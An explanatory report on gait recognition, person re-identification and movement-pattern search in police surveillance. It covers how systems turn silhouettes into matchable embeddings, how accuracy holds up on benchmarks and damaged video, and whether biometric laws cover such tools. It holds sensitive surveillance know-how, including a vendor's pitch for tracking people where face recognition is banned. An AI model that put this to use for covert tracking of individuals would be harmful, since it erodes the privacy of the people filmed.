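# Gait and Movement Recognition in Surveillance, and Whether the Law Covers It

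## What gait and movement recognition are

Gait recognition identifies people by the way they walk. A computer compares a recording of someone walking with stored recordings of walkers and ranks the stored recordings by similarity. Most systems use the shape of the body as well as its movement. Like fingerprint and face recognition, gait recognition is a form of biometrics, which is the recognition of people by measurable traits of their bodies or behaviour.

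Surveillance also uses two related technologies. Cross-camera tracking links sightings of the same person from different cameras, mostly by clothing and build. Movement-pattern search searches stored location records for people or vehicles whose movements fit a described pattern, such as a short trip to a border region and straight back. All of these technologies can work without an image of the face, but they use different data and give the police different results.

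### Three kinds of system

*A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Gait Recognition* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2022) divides gait recognition into five steps. First, a camera records people walking. Second, detection and tracking software extracts the stretch of video that shows each person, and the people building the system label these clips. Third, the system removes the background and the texture of the clothes, typically leaving a silhouette of the body in each frame. Fourth, a trained model converts the resulting sequence into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar whenever the same person walks past. Fifth, the system compares the unknown walker's embedding with those of every stored walker and ranks the stored walkers by similarity. If the stored recordings have names attached, the police get a ranked list of names.

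*Human Identification at a Distance* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 2025 round of an annual research competition, which used silhouettes of 859 people. Entrants received one labelled walk for each person and had to match a second, unlabelled walk to the right label, though the second might show the person from another angle, in other clothes, carrying something or partly hidden. The winning team, from Fujitsu, ranked the right person first for 94.2% of the unlabelled walks, a measure known as Rank-1 accuracy. Every unlabelled walk belonged to one of the labelled people, which is not guaranteed when a street camera films passers-by.

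Cross-camera tracking starts with a sighting of a person, who need not have been enrolled beforehand. *Person Re-identification* (Zheng, Yang and Hauptmann, 2016) divides a practical system into detection, which finds the people in each frame, tracking, which follows each of them while they remain in view, and retrieval, which finds the same person in footage from elsewhere. Researchers put most of their effort into retrieval. Retrieval models learn what a person looks like, including clothing and skin tone, whereas gait models try to separate the walk from those things (Sepas-Moghaddam and Etemad, 2021, *Deep Gait Recognition*). The two approaches overlap, since a system can use gait to link sightings of an unknown person, and *Evolution of ReID* (Bhuiyan, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) includes a review of gait biometrics among the surveys of re-identification.

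A commercial example is Track, made by the American video analytics company Veritone. According to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition bans* (2025), an agency can load it with footage from body cameras, drones, public YouTube videos or residents' doorbells and phones, then search by body size, gender, hair colour and style, shoes, clothing and accessories. Track then produces a timeline of one person's appearances across places and video feeds. The timeline can show that a person in a red coat at a station was later at a protest, but it does not name them.

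Movement-pattern search may involve no image of a body. The best-documented case is a US Border Patrol programme that Tau and Burke (2025) investigated for the Associated Press in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*. Roadside cameras photograph number plates, and software converts each photograph into text linked to a location. The agency uses these records to work out vehicles' usual movements, which it calls "patterns of life". An algorithm then flags vehicles for human inspection based on their origin, destination and route. The reporters could not establish exactly how the algorithm defines an odd route or a quick turnaround.

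Flock, a company that runs a large American network of plate readers, sells comparable searches to police. One finds vehicles that cameras often record together, and another finds vehicles that have been at several chosen locations. Officers can also get an alert when "suspect vehicles" have appeared in more than one state. Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2025) objects in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* that such tools generate suspicion, whereas older ones let officers investigate suspicions they already had. That seems right for the Border Patrol's flags but is less certain for Flock, since "suspect vehicles" could mean cars that the police were already looking for.

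### Verification, identification and re-identification

Researchers call the recording they want to identify the "probe" and the stored recordings they compare it with the "gallery". In work on cross-camera tracking, the probe is often called a "query". The size of the gallery matters a great deal, as does whether its entries include names.

Suppose a camera films a hooded burglar walking away from a shop. If the police already have a suspect, they can film the suspect walking and check whether the two walks match. This one-to-one comparison is called verification. If they have no suspect, they can compare the burglar's walk with those of several thousand named people in a gallery, a one-to-many comparison called identification. They can also compare it with the walks of everyone who passed the cameras at the nearest railway station that night, without knowing anyone's name. This is called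 re-identification, and a match would show only that the burglar was at the station at a particular time. Zheng and colleagues take their definition of re-identification from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who in 1961 described re-identifying a thing as identifying it as "the same particular as one encountered on a previous occasion".

The arithmetic is short. Bhuiyan and colleagues write the probe as q, the gallery as g₁ to gₙ, the function that turns an image into numbers as f, and the distance between two sets of numbers as d. The best match g* is the gallery entry at the smallest distance from the probe:

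g* = arg min d(f(q), f(gᵢ)), taken over all entries i in the gallery.

The formula doesn't use names, so the same calculation works for both identification and re-identification. Once somebody attaches names to the entries in a nameless gallery, it can be used to identify people.

The formula also always produces a best match. If the burglar never went near the station, some innocent traveller will still be the closest entry, and the system will rank that traveller first unless its operators have set a limit beyond which it reports no match. Shen and colleagues list determining whether a probe has any match in the gallery among the less-studied problems in gait research.

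### From a match to a name

Identifying a person once along a route is enough to put a name to a series of linked anonymous sightings. The person may pay by card, show a ticket, look up at a camera or unlock a front door. Tracking by appearance does not have to establish who someone is if it leads an officer to their home.

In October 2026, Indian police similarly began with an unidentified figure on video and ended by arresting a named man. The Hitavada's *Walking style analysis helps cops nab attacker* (2026) reported that officers went through footage from more than 80 cameras before arresting the 35-year-old on suspicion of attacking an 82-year-old woman in her home. The newspaper credits an analysis of the man's walking style, along with AI tools and "technical data". This doesn't show that a gait recognition program made the match, because officers can compare walks by eye.

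Vehicle movements are even easier to link to a person, because a number plate leads to a registered keeper. Tau and Burke describe Alek Schott, a Houston man who in 2022 drove to a town in south Texas, stayed overnight in a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border, met a colleague and drove home. Federal agents had noticed the trip and asked sheriff's deputies to stop his car. The deputies held Schott at the roadside for more than an hour, searched the car and found nothing. In another stop, in February 2025, a Texas police officer pulled over a parcel driver for doing 50 mph in a 45 mph zone, but the Border Patrol had requested the stop. The officer questioned the driver about his route based on plate-reader data, and prosecutors brought no charges.

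A customer can also identify people afterwards with a different product. Kimery (2026), in *Vendor pitches facial recognition layer for Flock camera data*, reports that the company Vidizmo is offering face recognition for footage that agencies export from Flock's cameras. An assessment of only the plate-reading system would miss this, because the identification happens later, in another company's software.

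### Clinics and expert witnesses

Doctors and physiotherapists have studied walking for much longer than the police have. Clinical gait analysis measures joint angles, stride length and the forces under the feet, often with reflective markers on the patient's body and pressure plates in the floor. Clinicians already know who the patient is and use these measurements to find out what is wrong with the walk, so that they can plan treatment for conditions such as cerebral palsy or follow a recovery.

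Forensic gait analysis is closer to police work, but a person carries it out. Edmond and Cunliffe (2016), in *Cinderella Story?*, describe it as comparing people in crime footage with reference images of a suspect, mainly by their movement and posture. They trace its rise to podiatrists who began to present themselves as forensic scientists. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Code of Practice for Forensic Gait Analysis* (2020) required practitioners to tell clients about the method's limits before taking a case. The method relies mostly on observation and much less on objective measurement, and little published data exists on how common particular gait features are. These features can help tell people apart, but on their own they could not pick one person out of an open population (one with no fixed list of candidates).

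An automated system searches a gallery of hundreds or thousands, which is close to what the code ruled out for experts. It also uses information that experts must ignore, because a silhouette contains the proportions of the whole body, and the code put height estimation and body mapping outside forensic gait analysis. Findings about one method, such as a program's score in a competition or a court's doubts about a podiatrist, therefore do not carry over to the other.

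### A short history

Research on recognising people by gait began in the 1990s. Shen and colleagues put the start early in the decade, while Sepas-Moghaddam and Etemad date the first method to 1997. The early experiments typically involved ten people at most. As the field developed, the Human Identification at a Distance programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid for methods and for shared recordings to test them on. By the middle of the 2000s, the standard datasets held over a hundred people, filmed from several angles, with and without coats and bags. Researchers designed the measurements by hand until about 2015, when they began switching to deep learning, in which a many-layered neural network learns from examples which features to use. Test datasets have since grown to more than 10,000 people indoors and more than 20,000 outdoors.

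Cross-camera tracking has a separate history. Zheng and colleagues trace it to a 1997 method for predicting how an object seen by one camera would appear in another, using features that included vehicle length. The term "person re-identification" appeared in 2005. A 2006 study matched 44 people across three cameras by visual appearance alone, and re-identification became a field of its own. Researchers began applying neural networks to it in 2014. The newest systems combine images with language, according to a survey by Bhuiyan and colleagues. In the survey's own experiments, pedestrian descriptions written by GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, modestly improved matching. Movement-pattern search developed more through police practice than through laboratory research. A former official told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol developed its pattern recognition with other agencies in Southern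 California about a decade ago, and another compared it to the hunches agents used to form in the field about smugglers' routes.

### What draws the police to these systems

Fingerprinting needs a surface that the person has touched, and face recognition needs a reasonably clear view of the face. Surveillance footage often lacks that view because the camera is far away, the picture is coarse, or the person has a hood up or is walking away. Gait can still be recognised in many of these conditions. In the most widely used research dataset, each walker is filmed from eleven angles, from head-on to directly behind. *GaitFace* (2026), a collection of faces and walks from 70 consenting volunteers, includes recordings from up to 100 metres away to imitate conditions at a border. The person filmed does not have to cooperate or even know about the camera.

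Sepas-Moghaddam and Etemad go further and call gait hard to forge, and so reliable for crime analysis. This overstates its reliability because, as they note in their own survey, tiredness, fear, excitement and injury all change how a person walks, and someone leaving the scene of a crime may well be in one of those states.

Cross-camera tracking also makes old footage useful. Investigators can search recordings in which no face is visible, a job that once would have taken an officer days. Veritone calls Track a "culling tool" for this work. Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the ACLU, told MIT Technology Review that it creates a power no police officer ever had, and that someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter has the same profile every day.

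Track also has a legal attraction. Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, told the magazine that the idea was to help find suspects "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". San Francisco and Oakland ban nearly all police use of face recognition, and Montana and Maine restrict it sharply. StateScoop (2024) reported that Veritone's website advertised that Track finds suspects "without using biometric data". Whether that is correct depends on how a given law defines biometric data. Wessler says the term usually covers lasting characteristics such as faces, fingerprints and gait, and excludes things that change, such as clothes, with body size somewhere in between. On that reading, laws that legislators built around faces and fingerprints also cover gait recognition, but they don't cover a search for a red coat and may not address records of where a car has been.

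## How a walk is turned into a signature that can be matched

A gait recognition system discards most of what the camera recorded when it turns a video into an embedding. The information it keeps determines whether it recognises people by their movement, build or clothing. Designers only partly control what it keeps, because a neural network learns to use whatever features best separate the people in its training data.

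### From video to silhouette

After detecting and tracking a walker, the system extracts the person's silhouette by labeling every pixel as person (usually white) or background (usually black). *RobustGait* (Sayera, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that older datasets relied on background subtraction, which compares each frame with the empty scene, while newer ones use neural networks.

The system then crops and resizes the silhouettes so that someone at the far end of a street fills as much of the picture as someone near the camera. *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical input of 30 frames, each 64 pixels high and 44 wide. Resizing removes a person's absolute height but keeps their proportions, so the silhouette still shows long legs or broad shoulders. Other systems skip the outline and estimate the positions of the joints,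 commonly as 17 points on the body.

For years, a standard way to condense a clip was the gait energy image, which Han and Bhanu introduced in the mid-2000s. It is simply the average of the silhouettes. Let B_t(x,y) be 1 if the pixel at position (x,y) belongs to the person in frame t, and 0 if it belongs to the background. Over T frames, the gait energy image is

G(x,y) = (1/T) Σ B_t(x,y), summed over t = 1 to T.

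A pixel in the middle of the chest belongs to the person in every frame, so its value is 1. A pixel that the shin covers in 6 frames out of 30 has a value of 0.2. The averaged image shows a sharp torso with blurred arms and legs. The blur reflects how far the limbs swing, but the average does not depend on the order of the frames, so a clip played backwards gives the same image. *Watch Where You Move* (2025) attributes the method's weaker accuracy to this loss of timing, and *GaitSnippet* (2025) notes that averaging also loses fine detail.

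### Training the encoder and comparing walks

Modern systems feed the silhouettes into a neural network instead. The network computes features for the frames, merges them over time and cuts the result into horizontal strips, roughly from head to feet. DeepGaitV2, the network in *Exploring Deep Models for Practical Gait Recognition* (Fan, Hou et al., 2023), uses 16 strips, each with its own final layer, so the embedding is a stack of 16 shorter embeddings. *OpenGait* (Fan, Liang et al., 2022) averages the distances between matching strips to get the distance between two walks. For one older system, this gave better results than its developers had obtained by joining the strips into one long list.

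The network learns from groups of three recordings, called triplets. One is the anchor (a), another shows the same person (p, for positive) and the last shows someone else (n, for negative). If d is the distance between two embeddings, the triplet loss is

max(0, d(a,p) − d(a,n) + m).

The loss falls to zero once the anchor recording is closer to the other recording of the same person than to the stranger's by at least the margin m. Until then, the training program adjusts the network to reduce the loss.

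Suppose each embedding has only three numbers, though real ones can have thousands, and m is 0.3. Early in training, the network places Anna in a T-shirt at (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), Anna in a coat at (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) and Ben in a T-shirt at (0.2, 0.9, 0.6). The straight-line distance between Anna's two walks is 1.0, and the distance from Anna in a T-shirt to Ben is 0.5. The network has grouped the two T-shirt walks together, so the loss is 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. After more training, Anna in a coat has moved to (0.2, 0.5, 0.7) and Ben to (0.8, 0.5, 0.1). The distances are now 0.2 and 1.0, and because 0.2 − 1.0 + 0.3 = −0.5 is below zero, the loss is zero.

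Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures*, use this margin of 0.3 and concentrate on the hardest cases, comparing each anchor with the most distant recording of the same person and the nearest recording of anyone else. Most current systems add a second objective, cross-entropy loss, which trains the network to identify the right person among those in the training data. Those identities are of little use after training because the system has to match people it has never seen. In the usual test on CASIA-B, an indoor dataset of 124 people, the network trains on 74 people and has to match the other 50.

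Matching uses the same kind of distance. Say an unknown walker's embedding is (0.5, 0.1, 0.7), and the gallery holds Carla at (0.5, 0.4, 0.3), David at (0.5, 0.1, 0.9) and Elif at (0.5, 0.9, 0.1). The distances are 0.5, 0.2 and 1.0, so the system ranks David first. Without David in the gallery, it would rank Carla first, unless its operators had set a maximum distance below 0.5.

### Silhouettes, skeletons and 3D bodies

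GaitSet, from 2019, was one of the most influential networks of this kind. It processes each silhouette separately and then keeps the highest value of each feature across the whole clip. Like the gait energy image, it ignores the order of the frames, but it combines them only after extracting features, so it loses less detail. Its developers reasoned that the shape of a silhouette already reveals its place in the stride, since legs apart, for example, means the person is mid-step. GaitSet is now mainly of historical interest. In *OpenGait*, Fan and colleagues removed two of GaitSet's more elaborate components and got about the same accuracy or better with over 80% fewer trained weights.

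DeepGaitV2 differs from GaitSet in having many more layers and, in its main versions, filters that span neighbouring frames as well as neighbouring pixels, which let the network respond to motion directly. The extra layers improve accuracy on real-world footage such as Gait3D, which shows 4,000 people filmed by 39 cameras in a supermarket, but reduce it on indoor laboratory datasets. Fan and colleagues think laboratory recordings vary in too few ways, so a network can succeed by picking out something that never changes instead of learning the walk. They cite an earlier finding that networks trained on people in many different outfits came to focus on faces and shoes.

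Skeleton methods should avoid much of this problem, because they record the positions of joints and not clothing. But they also discard the contours of the body, and joints are hard to locate in a small, blurry figure. 3D body models are a compromise. The usual one, SMPL, is a mesh of 6,890 points that software bends and reshapes to fit the person in the video. The mesh represents the person's build as well as their pose, and the software can turn it to face any direction.

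It is less clear whether a 3D body model adds much to silhouettes. In *OpenGait*, Fan and colleagues retested SMPLGait, which combines the two. Adding the 3D model raised Rank-1 accuracy on Gait3D from 42.9% to 46.3% with SMPLGait's original silhouette network, but lowered it from 56.5% to 55.2% with a stronger one. They suggest that the 3D model describes a body with too few numbers to capture subtle differences, and that fitting it from a single camera is still error-prone.

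The same doubt applies to *Beyond Motion Pattern* (Dao, Tran and colleagues, 2025), which estimates the turning forces at each joint from ordinary video. Adding these estimates to SMPLGait raised its accuracy on Gait3D from 46.0% to 47.3%. On CASIA-B, the gain was 2.7 percentage points for people in coats. These are improvements to a weak system, and a stronger one might already extract the same information from the silhouettes.

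*BigGait* (Ye, Fan and colleagues, 2024) does without the separate program that cuts out the silhouette. It passes colour video through DINOv2, a general-purpose image model trained on unlabelled pictures, and leaves that model unchanged. A small added module then separates the person from the background, adapts the features for gait and smooths them. The smoothing penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring points to reduce the effect of logos and patterns, which tend to have sharp edges. Ye and colleagues concede that gradual changes in texture can remain after smoothing and that they cannot fully suppress clothing.

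Even so, BigGait does well when people change clothes. In the supplement to *BigGait* (2024), it ranks the right person first in 82.6% of cases after a complete change of outfit, compared with 78.6% for DeepGaitV2, which uses silhouettes, and 5.0% for one skeleton method. BigGait is therefore not simply matching outfits, but these results do not establish that it relies on the walk, because a system that receives colour video may also use a face or a hairstyle.

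### What DPAGait and Origins add

Recent designs mostly combine these inputs. *It Takes Two* (2024) pairs silhouettes with maps that label each part of the body, on the grounds that the maps hold more information while silhouettes are simpler and so more dependable. *DPAGait* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds the extra information to the silhouette itself, because most of a silhouette is solid white or black. A patch from the middle of the torso is the same for everybody, so it doesn't help the network tell people apart.

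DPAGait fills this empty space by drawing the skeleton inside the outline, with circles for the joints and lines for the limbs. It also merges each run of three consecutive skeleton drawings into one picture, weighted to emphasise what changed between them, so that a single image contains a little movement. A separate branch compresses the pose of a 3D body model to 16 numbers per frame. A small network then combines the two branches. For each feature, it computes a value between 0 and 1 that sets how far the result moves from the 2D branch towards the 3D one. Lin and colleagues tested the inputs step by step on three datasets, including SUSTech1K, which was filmed outdoors, and CCPG, which shows people in many changes of clothes.

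| Input (Rank-1 accuracy, %) | SUSTech1K | CCPG | Gait3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 77.4 | 83.3 | 74.4 |
| Skeleton | 47.3 | 60.5 | 22.4 |
| Silhouette with skeleton drawn in | 81.0 | 85.7 | 79.2 |
| The same, with three-frame movement | 81.3 | 85.9 | 81.1 |
| The same, with 3D body model | 85.6 | 86.4 | 81.6 |

Adding the skeleton produces most of the improvement on CCPG and Gait3D. The 3D body model adds 4.3 points on SUSTech1K but only half a point on the other two datasets, which fits the earlier *OpenGait* result fairly well.

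Origins, a system by Huang and colleagues, uses ordinary silhouettes but changes how the network is trained. Training on triplets teaches a network only which walks belong together. Huang and colleagues argue that the network may then use different cues in different conditions, such as posture when clothes change and body geometry when the camera angle changes, which makes the resulting embeddings hard to compare. Origins therefore adds a "unified template", a list of numbers learned from the whole training set. During training, the network has to reconstruct the features of every walk from variations on this template. This approach borrows from diffusion models, which generate images in many small steps, but Origins adds no noise and generates no images. The template also helps determine which frames the network emphasises when it condenses a clip.

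Origins raised accuracy over the same network without the template, from 84.4% to 90.3% for people in coats on CASIA-B and from 73.6% to 75.8% on Gait3D. The Gait3D gain is rather fragile. Accuracy was still 75.3% without the reconstruction step, but it fell back to 73.7% with twice as many variations on the template. The gain for people in coats held up in every setting tested. One Origins author also works for Watrix, a Chinese company that sells gait recognition, as do two co-authors of DeepGaitV2 and *OpenGait*.

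### Movement, body shape and clothing

To find out what a network relies on, researchers run ablation experiments, removing one kind of information and measuring how much accuracy falls. The easiest to remove is the order of the frames. When Fan and colleagues shuffled the frames given to DeepGaitV2, accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points on CASIA-B, 3.7 on the larger indoor dataset OU-MVLP, 12.7 on Gait3D and 15.8 on GREW, an outdoor dataset of more than 26,000 people. These drops probably exaggerate the importance of order, because a network built around sequences will do badly when they are scrambled. A fairer test compares a version of DeepGaitV2 that uses order with one designed to work without it. The version that uses order was more accurate by 0.8, 1.9, 6.2 and 9.1 points on the four datasets respectively.

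Timing matters more on realistic footage than in the laboratory, but a system can reach most of its accuracy without it. Such a system can still use movement, because a jumbled set of silhouettes shows how far someone's legs part and how high their knees rise. A single frame doesn't show that range of movement, but *On Learning Disentangled Representations for Gait Recognition* (2019) reports that the body-shape half of its system worked notably well on one frame. The performance of both halves levelled off at about ten frames, or 0.7 seconds, which is usually less than a full stride.

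Hanisch, Muschter and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Person Identification Through Gait*, separated posture from movement more cleanly. They used recordings of 57 people walking with 62 reflective markers on their bodies, so clothing and camera angle played no part. A program given only each person's average pose over a stride identified the walker in 91% of test strides, and one given only the first pose did so in 94%. When they kept only the changes from one pose to the next, accuracy did not fall. Accuracy was 100% with the legs alone and still 97% with the legs removed.

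They conclude that gait data is highly redundant, with a person's identity showing up in many parts of it. The test was easy, because it involved few people and the training data included other strides by each of them. The separation was also imperfect, because someone with long legs moves their feet further between frames, so changes in pose still depend partly on build. Even so, the redundancy means that a person who deliberately changed their walk might still be recognisable by their proportions, which would stay the same.

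Lei and colleagues tested the effect of clothing, but on basketball players taking free throws rather than people walking. They collected 4,583 clips of 120 professionals and trained the same networks on colour video and on silhouettes. When players wore the same jerseys in training and testing, one network identified the right player in 98.6% of colour clips and 98.4% of silhouette clips. When the jerseys differed, accuracy fell to 5.3% for colour and 89.1% for silhouettes. The colour video showed the same movement as the silhouettes, but the network had learned to recognise players by their jerseys. The gap was much smaller (84.9% for colour and 92.6% for silhouettes) when the network had to match clips of the same player within the test set, where both clips could show the same new jersey.

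Lei and colleagues also shuffled the frames and retrained the networks. One silhouette network's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 43.8%, while another's fell only from 95.7% to 80.8%, so how much a network relies on movement depends heavily on its design. Blurring the edges of the silhouettes lowered accuracy by just one to three points. They took this as evidence that the networks were not relying on body shape, which goes too far, because blurring an edge does not change the ratio of leg to torso, and an image model that saw only the first silhouette of each clip still identified 77% of the players. Professionals have also practised free throws thousands of times, so a free throw may be more distinctive than a walk.

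Skeletons omit the body's outline, but results from them do not settle how much recognition depends on movement. The low skeleton scores in Lin and colleagues' table suggest that contours are essential, but the same paper lists a skeleton method at 77.4% on GREW, almost level with DeepGaitV2 on silhouettes at 77.7%. The quality of the joint estimates probably explains part of the difference between datasets. Skeletons also keep limb lengths, so even a perfect skeleton would not isolate movement.

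Some developers now try to make their networks focus on the walk itself. *On Denoising Walking Videos for Gait Recognition* (2025) describes a system that learns separate maps of appearance and motion. The appearance map largely avoids richly textured areas. *Language-Guided and Motion-Aware Gait Representation for Generalizable Recognition* (2026) uses written descriptions of the body parts involved in walking to direct the network's attention. The system's motion module reduced accuracy when applied to raw image features, and improved it only after the text had focused those features on moving parts.

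The evidence as a whole suggests that silhouette systems use both movement and build, in proportions that vary with the network and the footage. Systems that work from colour video can also use clothing, and tend to do so unless their training discourages it.

### Where the steps fail

An error in the silhouette affects every later step, most clearly in the dark. On SUSTech1K, Lin and colleagues list DeepGaitV2 at 83.5% for normal walks and 27.3% at night. A skeleton method scored only 55.0% in normal conditions but 43.9% at night, presumably because its software could still find joints where the outline had broken up. Ragged silhouettes can also cancel the benefit of a design that works indoors. GaitPart, a network from 2020, processes each horizontal strip of the body separately, which helped on CASIA-B. On Gait3D, Fan and colleagues found that using ordinary filters instead raised its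 accuracy from 29.2% to 36.2%. They suspect poor segmentation, because if the outline is cut badly, a strip that contains the knee in one frame may contain the thigh in the next.

Occlusion, where a parked car or another pedestrian hides part of the body, has a similar effect. Sayera and colleagues rank it with blur and compression among the most damaging problems. A 3D body model can fill in a hidden leg, but it relies on what bodies usually look like, and this person may walk differently.

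Coats and bags make recognition less accurate even when the segmentation is perfect, because they become part of the outline. A long coat hides the thighs and widens the body, and a rucksack changes the shape of the back. Before Huang and colleagues added their template, their network scored 98.2% on CASIA-B for normal walks, 95.8% with bags and 84.4% with coats. The finished system still scored only 64.8% on SUSTech1K when people changed clothes outdoors.

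A silhouette is flat, so its shape depends on the camera angle. From the side, the legs visibly open and close, but from the front they swing towards the camera and the outline hardly changes. The network therefore has to link two very different sets of pictures to one person. Shoppers in a supermarket also turn, slow down and stop, unlike laboratory volunteers walking along a marked path.

A network can extract a lot from ten frames, so short clips are less of a problem than they might seem. Set-based networks like GaitSet tolerate gaps in a clip better than networks that rely on the order of frames. According to *GaitSnippet*, networks that use order also have difficulty connecting distant moments once a sequence passes about 200 frames.

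The encoder can also fail if the new footage differs from its training data, even when every earlier step has worked. DPAGait scored 81.6% on Gait3D after training on other people from the same supermarket cameras, but only 28.8% when Lin and colleagues trained it on CCPG instead.

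## What the accuracy figures measure

Rank-1 accuracy, or how often a system ranks the right person first, depends on the test as much as on the system. It rises if there are few people to choose from, if little changed between the recordings being compared, or if the network was trained on footage from the same cameras. A score above 95% may come from a search among 50 volunteers who walked along the same indoor path several times.

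Nearly all published scores come from closed-set tests, in which everyone the system has to identify is also in the gallery. Police searches are usually open-set, meaning the person may not be in the gallery, and Rank-1 accuracy does not measure how well a system handles such searches.

### The test sets

CASIA-B, the indoor dataset of 124 people, dates from 2006 and is still widely used. Its test covers 50 of those people, and the gallery holds four normal walks for each. A good score shows that a method can recognize people from a new angle or in a coat when almost everything else stays the same.

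CCPG focuses on changes of clothing. *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* (2026) lists 200 people and more than 16,000 clips, in which people change their top, their trousers or the whole outfit. SUSTech1K has 1,050 people filmed outdoors, some of them under umbrellas, partly hidden or filmed at night. CCGR has fewer people (970) but about 1.58 million clips from 33 angles. It varies many covariates, the researchers' term for things that change a recording without changing the person. Huang and colleagues used CCGR-MINI, a smaller version with all 970 people but fewer than 50,000 clips.

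Gait3D, filmed in a supermarket, and GREW, filmed outdoors with more than 26,000 people, are closer to surveillance. Guo, Zhu and colleagues built GREW from the footage of 882 cameras in large public areas, all recorded on one day in July 2020 (*Gait Recognition in the Wild*, 2022). The authorities in charge permitted the filming, and there were signs to inform visitors. Twenty annotators then spent three months linking clips of the same person.

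### From the laboratory to the street

The table compares the scores of two older networks with the highest scores that Lin and colleagues or Huang and colleagues list in their 2026 papers. The CASIA-B scores for DeepGaitV2 come from Sayera and colleagues. Every network was trained and tested on different people from the same dataset.

| Test (Rank-1 accuracy, %) | People in the test | GaitSet (2019) | DeepGaitV2 (2023) | Highest in the 2026 papers |
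|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-B, normal walk | 50 | 95.0 | 97.3 | 99.3 |
| CASIA-B, coat | 50 | 70.4 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| CCPG, whole outfit changed | 100 | 60.2 | 78.6 | 88.6 |
| CCGR-MINI | 399 | 13.8 | 39.4 | 41.5 |
| SUSTech1K, all conditions | 850 | 65.0 | 77.4 | 87.8 |
| Gait3D | 1,000 | 36.7 | 74.4 | 85.6 |
| GREW | 6,000 | 46.3 | 77.7 | 85.8 |

GaitSet's accuracy was nearly 60 percentage points lower in the supermarket than for normal walks in the laboratory. For the best recent systems, the gap is about 14 points. It is wider for systems that use only the body's pose. One of the newest of these, *MHRGait* (2026), reaches 97.2% for normal walks on a reprocessed version of CASIA-B but 67.8% on SUSTech1K. CCGR-MINI remains difficult for all systems.

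Differences of a few points between systems mean little, because scores for the same network can vary as much between papers or test rules. Lin and colleagues list DeepGaitV2 at 77.4% on SUSTech1K, while Huang and colleagues list it at 82.3%. On CCPG, Huang and colleagues give the network an average of 83.3% under the usual rules for gait tests and 93.7% under rules from re-identification research.

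Training data makes a much larger difference. A police force that installs gait recognition at a station is unlikely to have thousands of labelled walks from that station's cameras, so it is more realistic to train the network on one dataset and test it on another. DPAGait's accuracy on Gait3D dropped when it was trained on CCPG, and it was also low, at 26.3%, when it was trained on SUSTech1K.

Sayera and colleagues took networks trained on CASIA-B and tested them on MEVID, a street dataset that shows 158 people in 598 different outfits, filmed by 33 cameras over 73 days. The standard network ranked the right person first in only 6.3% of cases, and training methods designed for poor video raised this to 9.2%. CASIA-B is a very small training set, so a commercial system trained on more data would probably do better. Still, a network's CASIA-B score doesn't show how well it would perform on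 cameras like these.

### Clothes and bags

*MMGait* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) recorded 725 people over a month, including walks with their own backpacks and walks after changing both upper and lower garments. DeepGaitV2 ranked the right person first in 98.7% of normal walks, 97.0% of walks with a backpack and 58.7% of walks in changed clothes. The best silhouette network reached 61.0% in changed clothes, compared with the 90.3% that Huang and colleagues report on CASIA-B for coats, a fairly mild change of clothing. Part of that difference comes from the size of the test, since Wang and colleagues searched among 525 people rather than 50.

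When people had changed clothes, accuracy was higher with other sensors, at 78.8% for infrared video and 76.6% for a laser scanner. Wang and colleagues think infrared helps because it suppresses colour and texture while keeping the structure of the body. These gains are of limited use for searching old footage from ordinary cameras.

High scores on CCPG also depend on training with CCPG, which shows the same person in several outfits. Gait3D has hardly any such examples because it was recorded in a supermarket, where few people change clothes during a visit. When Lin and colleagues trained DPAGait on Gait3D and tested it on CCPG, it recognised 83.8% of people when only a bag had changed and 15.0% when the whole outfit had changed.

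GREW has a related problem. Guo and colleagues broke down the results of their own network, SPOSGait, by what people wore and carried. People without bags were the hardest to recognise, at 62.3%, against 74.5% for people with backpacks and 79.5% for people with handbags. On CASIA-B, people without bags are the easiest. The difference is probably because GREW covers a single day. Somebody who carries a handbag past one camera will usually carry it past the next, so the bag becomes part of the outline that the network matches. GREW scores are therefore better evidence about following someone through a city for an afternoon than about finding them a month later.

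### Damaged video and poor silhouettes

Sayera and colleagues designed *RobustGait* to measure how poor video affects gait recognition. They damaged clips from CASIA-B, CCPG and SUSTech1K in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. The damage included blur, electronic noise, fog, rain, snow, darkness, frozen or missing frames, and objects in front of the walker. They altered the colour video before extracting the silhouettes, so that errors could build up as they would in practice. Earlier studies had often altered the finished silhouettes instead. They tested six recognition networks and, in the main experiments, damaged the probes but left the gallery clean.

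In tests on CASIA-B, DeepGaitV2's accuracy fell sharply from the 86.5% it scored on undamaged video. The test included 50 people, so guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

| Damage (Rank-1 accuracy, %) | Mildest | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkened picture | 86.1 | 86.6 | 86.5 |
| Snow | 72.1 | 66.5 | 72.1 |
| Object in front of the walker | 73.5 | 54.6 | 14.9 |
| Rain | 83.4 | 25.2 | 2.3 |
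| Fog | 47.3 | 23.1 | 2.8 |
| Out of focus | 66.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Random noise | 72.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 |

In tests by Sayera and colleagues, darkening the video on a computer made no difference to accuracy, while even the mildest fog nearly halved it. Their conclusion that weather and lighting do only modest harm holds for the average of the category. The result for darkness is not reassuring, because Huang and colleagues' system scored 29.6% on real night footage in SUSTech1K, compared with 91.4% for normal walks. Darkening a good video probably leaves the outline of the body recoverable, whereas a camera at night may never record it.

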